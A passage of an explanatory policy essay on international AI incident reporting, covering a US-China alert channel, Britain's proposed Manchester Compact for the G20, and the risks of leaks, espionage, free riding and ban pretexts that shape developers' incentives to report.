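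On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let the two sides alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no start date. A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

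Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). The two countries have agreed to create a channel, but there is no public evidence that it is working or has carried a warning.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, has an interest in the idea because it is developing its own crisis communications system. But experience with nuclear weapons supports their argument. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 had staff on duty around the clock and exchanged routine notices as well as urgent ones.

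The channel could help with one gap in the water company's case, because the American evaluator could tell its own government, which could alert Beijing, and Beijing could alert the developer. But the incident happened in Germany, and neither Germany nor the EU is part of the arrangement. The two governments might also disagree about whether one town's water supply was serious enough for an alert.

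### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement on 30 November 2026. The "Manchester Compact" would have four principles, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
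- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on the compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Britain is putting this international effort ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact is so far a set of principles with no agreed text.

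Burnham told MPs that the proposal came from conversations with AISI, leading developers and other governments. He quoted a letter in which AISI said it believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. AISI sees unreleased models, which makes its judgement worth hearing, but it also stands to gain from greater demand for testing. Developers have an interest in helping to write rules they will have to follow.

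The G20 includes the United States, China, Germany and the EU, so the compact could bring in every government involved in the water company's incident. But as announced, it covers reporting only by developers, not by hosts or evaluators. The announcement also doesn't mention the export controls, sanctions and secrecy laws that can prevent reporting. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so each country would still have to change its own rules. The fourth principle may be the hardest to agree on, because a developer that publishes weights can't control who uses them.

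### Leaks, spying, free riding and pretexts for bans

If an incident report explains how a model helped someone make a pathogen, every extra reader adds to the risk. A two-part report would reduce that risk. Many people could receive a short warning that names the model and the type of harm, while the full details went only to those who need them to investigate or make a fix. Even a short warning gives attackers a hint, which matters more for a biological weapon than in the water company's case, where the attacker already knows the method.

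Foreign intelligence services would also want this information. Under China's rule on software flaws, reports already go to a system that its spies can access, and China has reason to suspect American agencies too. Hurel and colleagues treat state-backed theft through evaluators as a serious risk. Warning all affected hosts at once would shorten any one country's head start, and letting investigators view records without copying them would limit what they could take away. Neither measure would prove that a safety institute withholds the information from its own government's hackers. Governments may therefore share findings about accidents long before they share working attacks.

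Free riding is more of a problem for testing than for reporting. Britain could spend millions of pounds on a test whose results other countries use for free. But once AISI has found a fault, telling another country takes little effort, and a repair there may protect British users too. The body running a scheme could reserve detailed findings for members that help pay for it or send in reports of their own. Withholding urgent warnings in the same way would be unwise, because it would leave the same model exposed in countries that hadn't contributed.

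Developers may fear that a government will use their reports as an excuse for a ban it already wanted. Suppose a ban would cost a developer 100 units of money, reporting an incident brings a 20% chance of a ban, and staying silent brings a 10% chance that officials find out and ban the model anyway. Reporting then costs 20 on average and silence costs 10, so a developer that considers only money stays silent. If a rule reduced the chance of a ban after an honest report to 5%, reporting would cost 5 on average and become the cheaper choice.

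Governments could promise not to punish prompt and honest reporting, and to base any ban on evidence that an independent tester has confirmed. They can't credibly promise to ignore a grave danger just because the developer reported it. A government that wanted to exclude a Chinese developer could still find another reason, so these promises would be most believable where the developer could challenge the ban in court.
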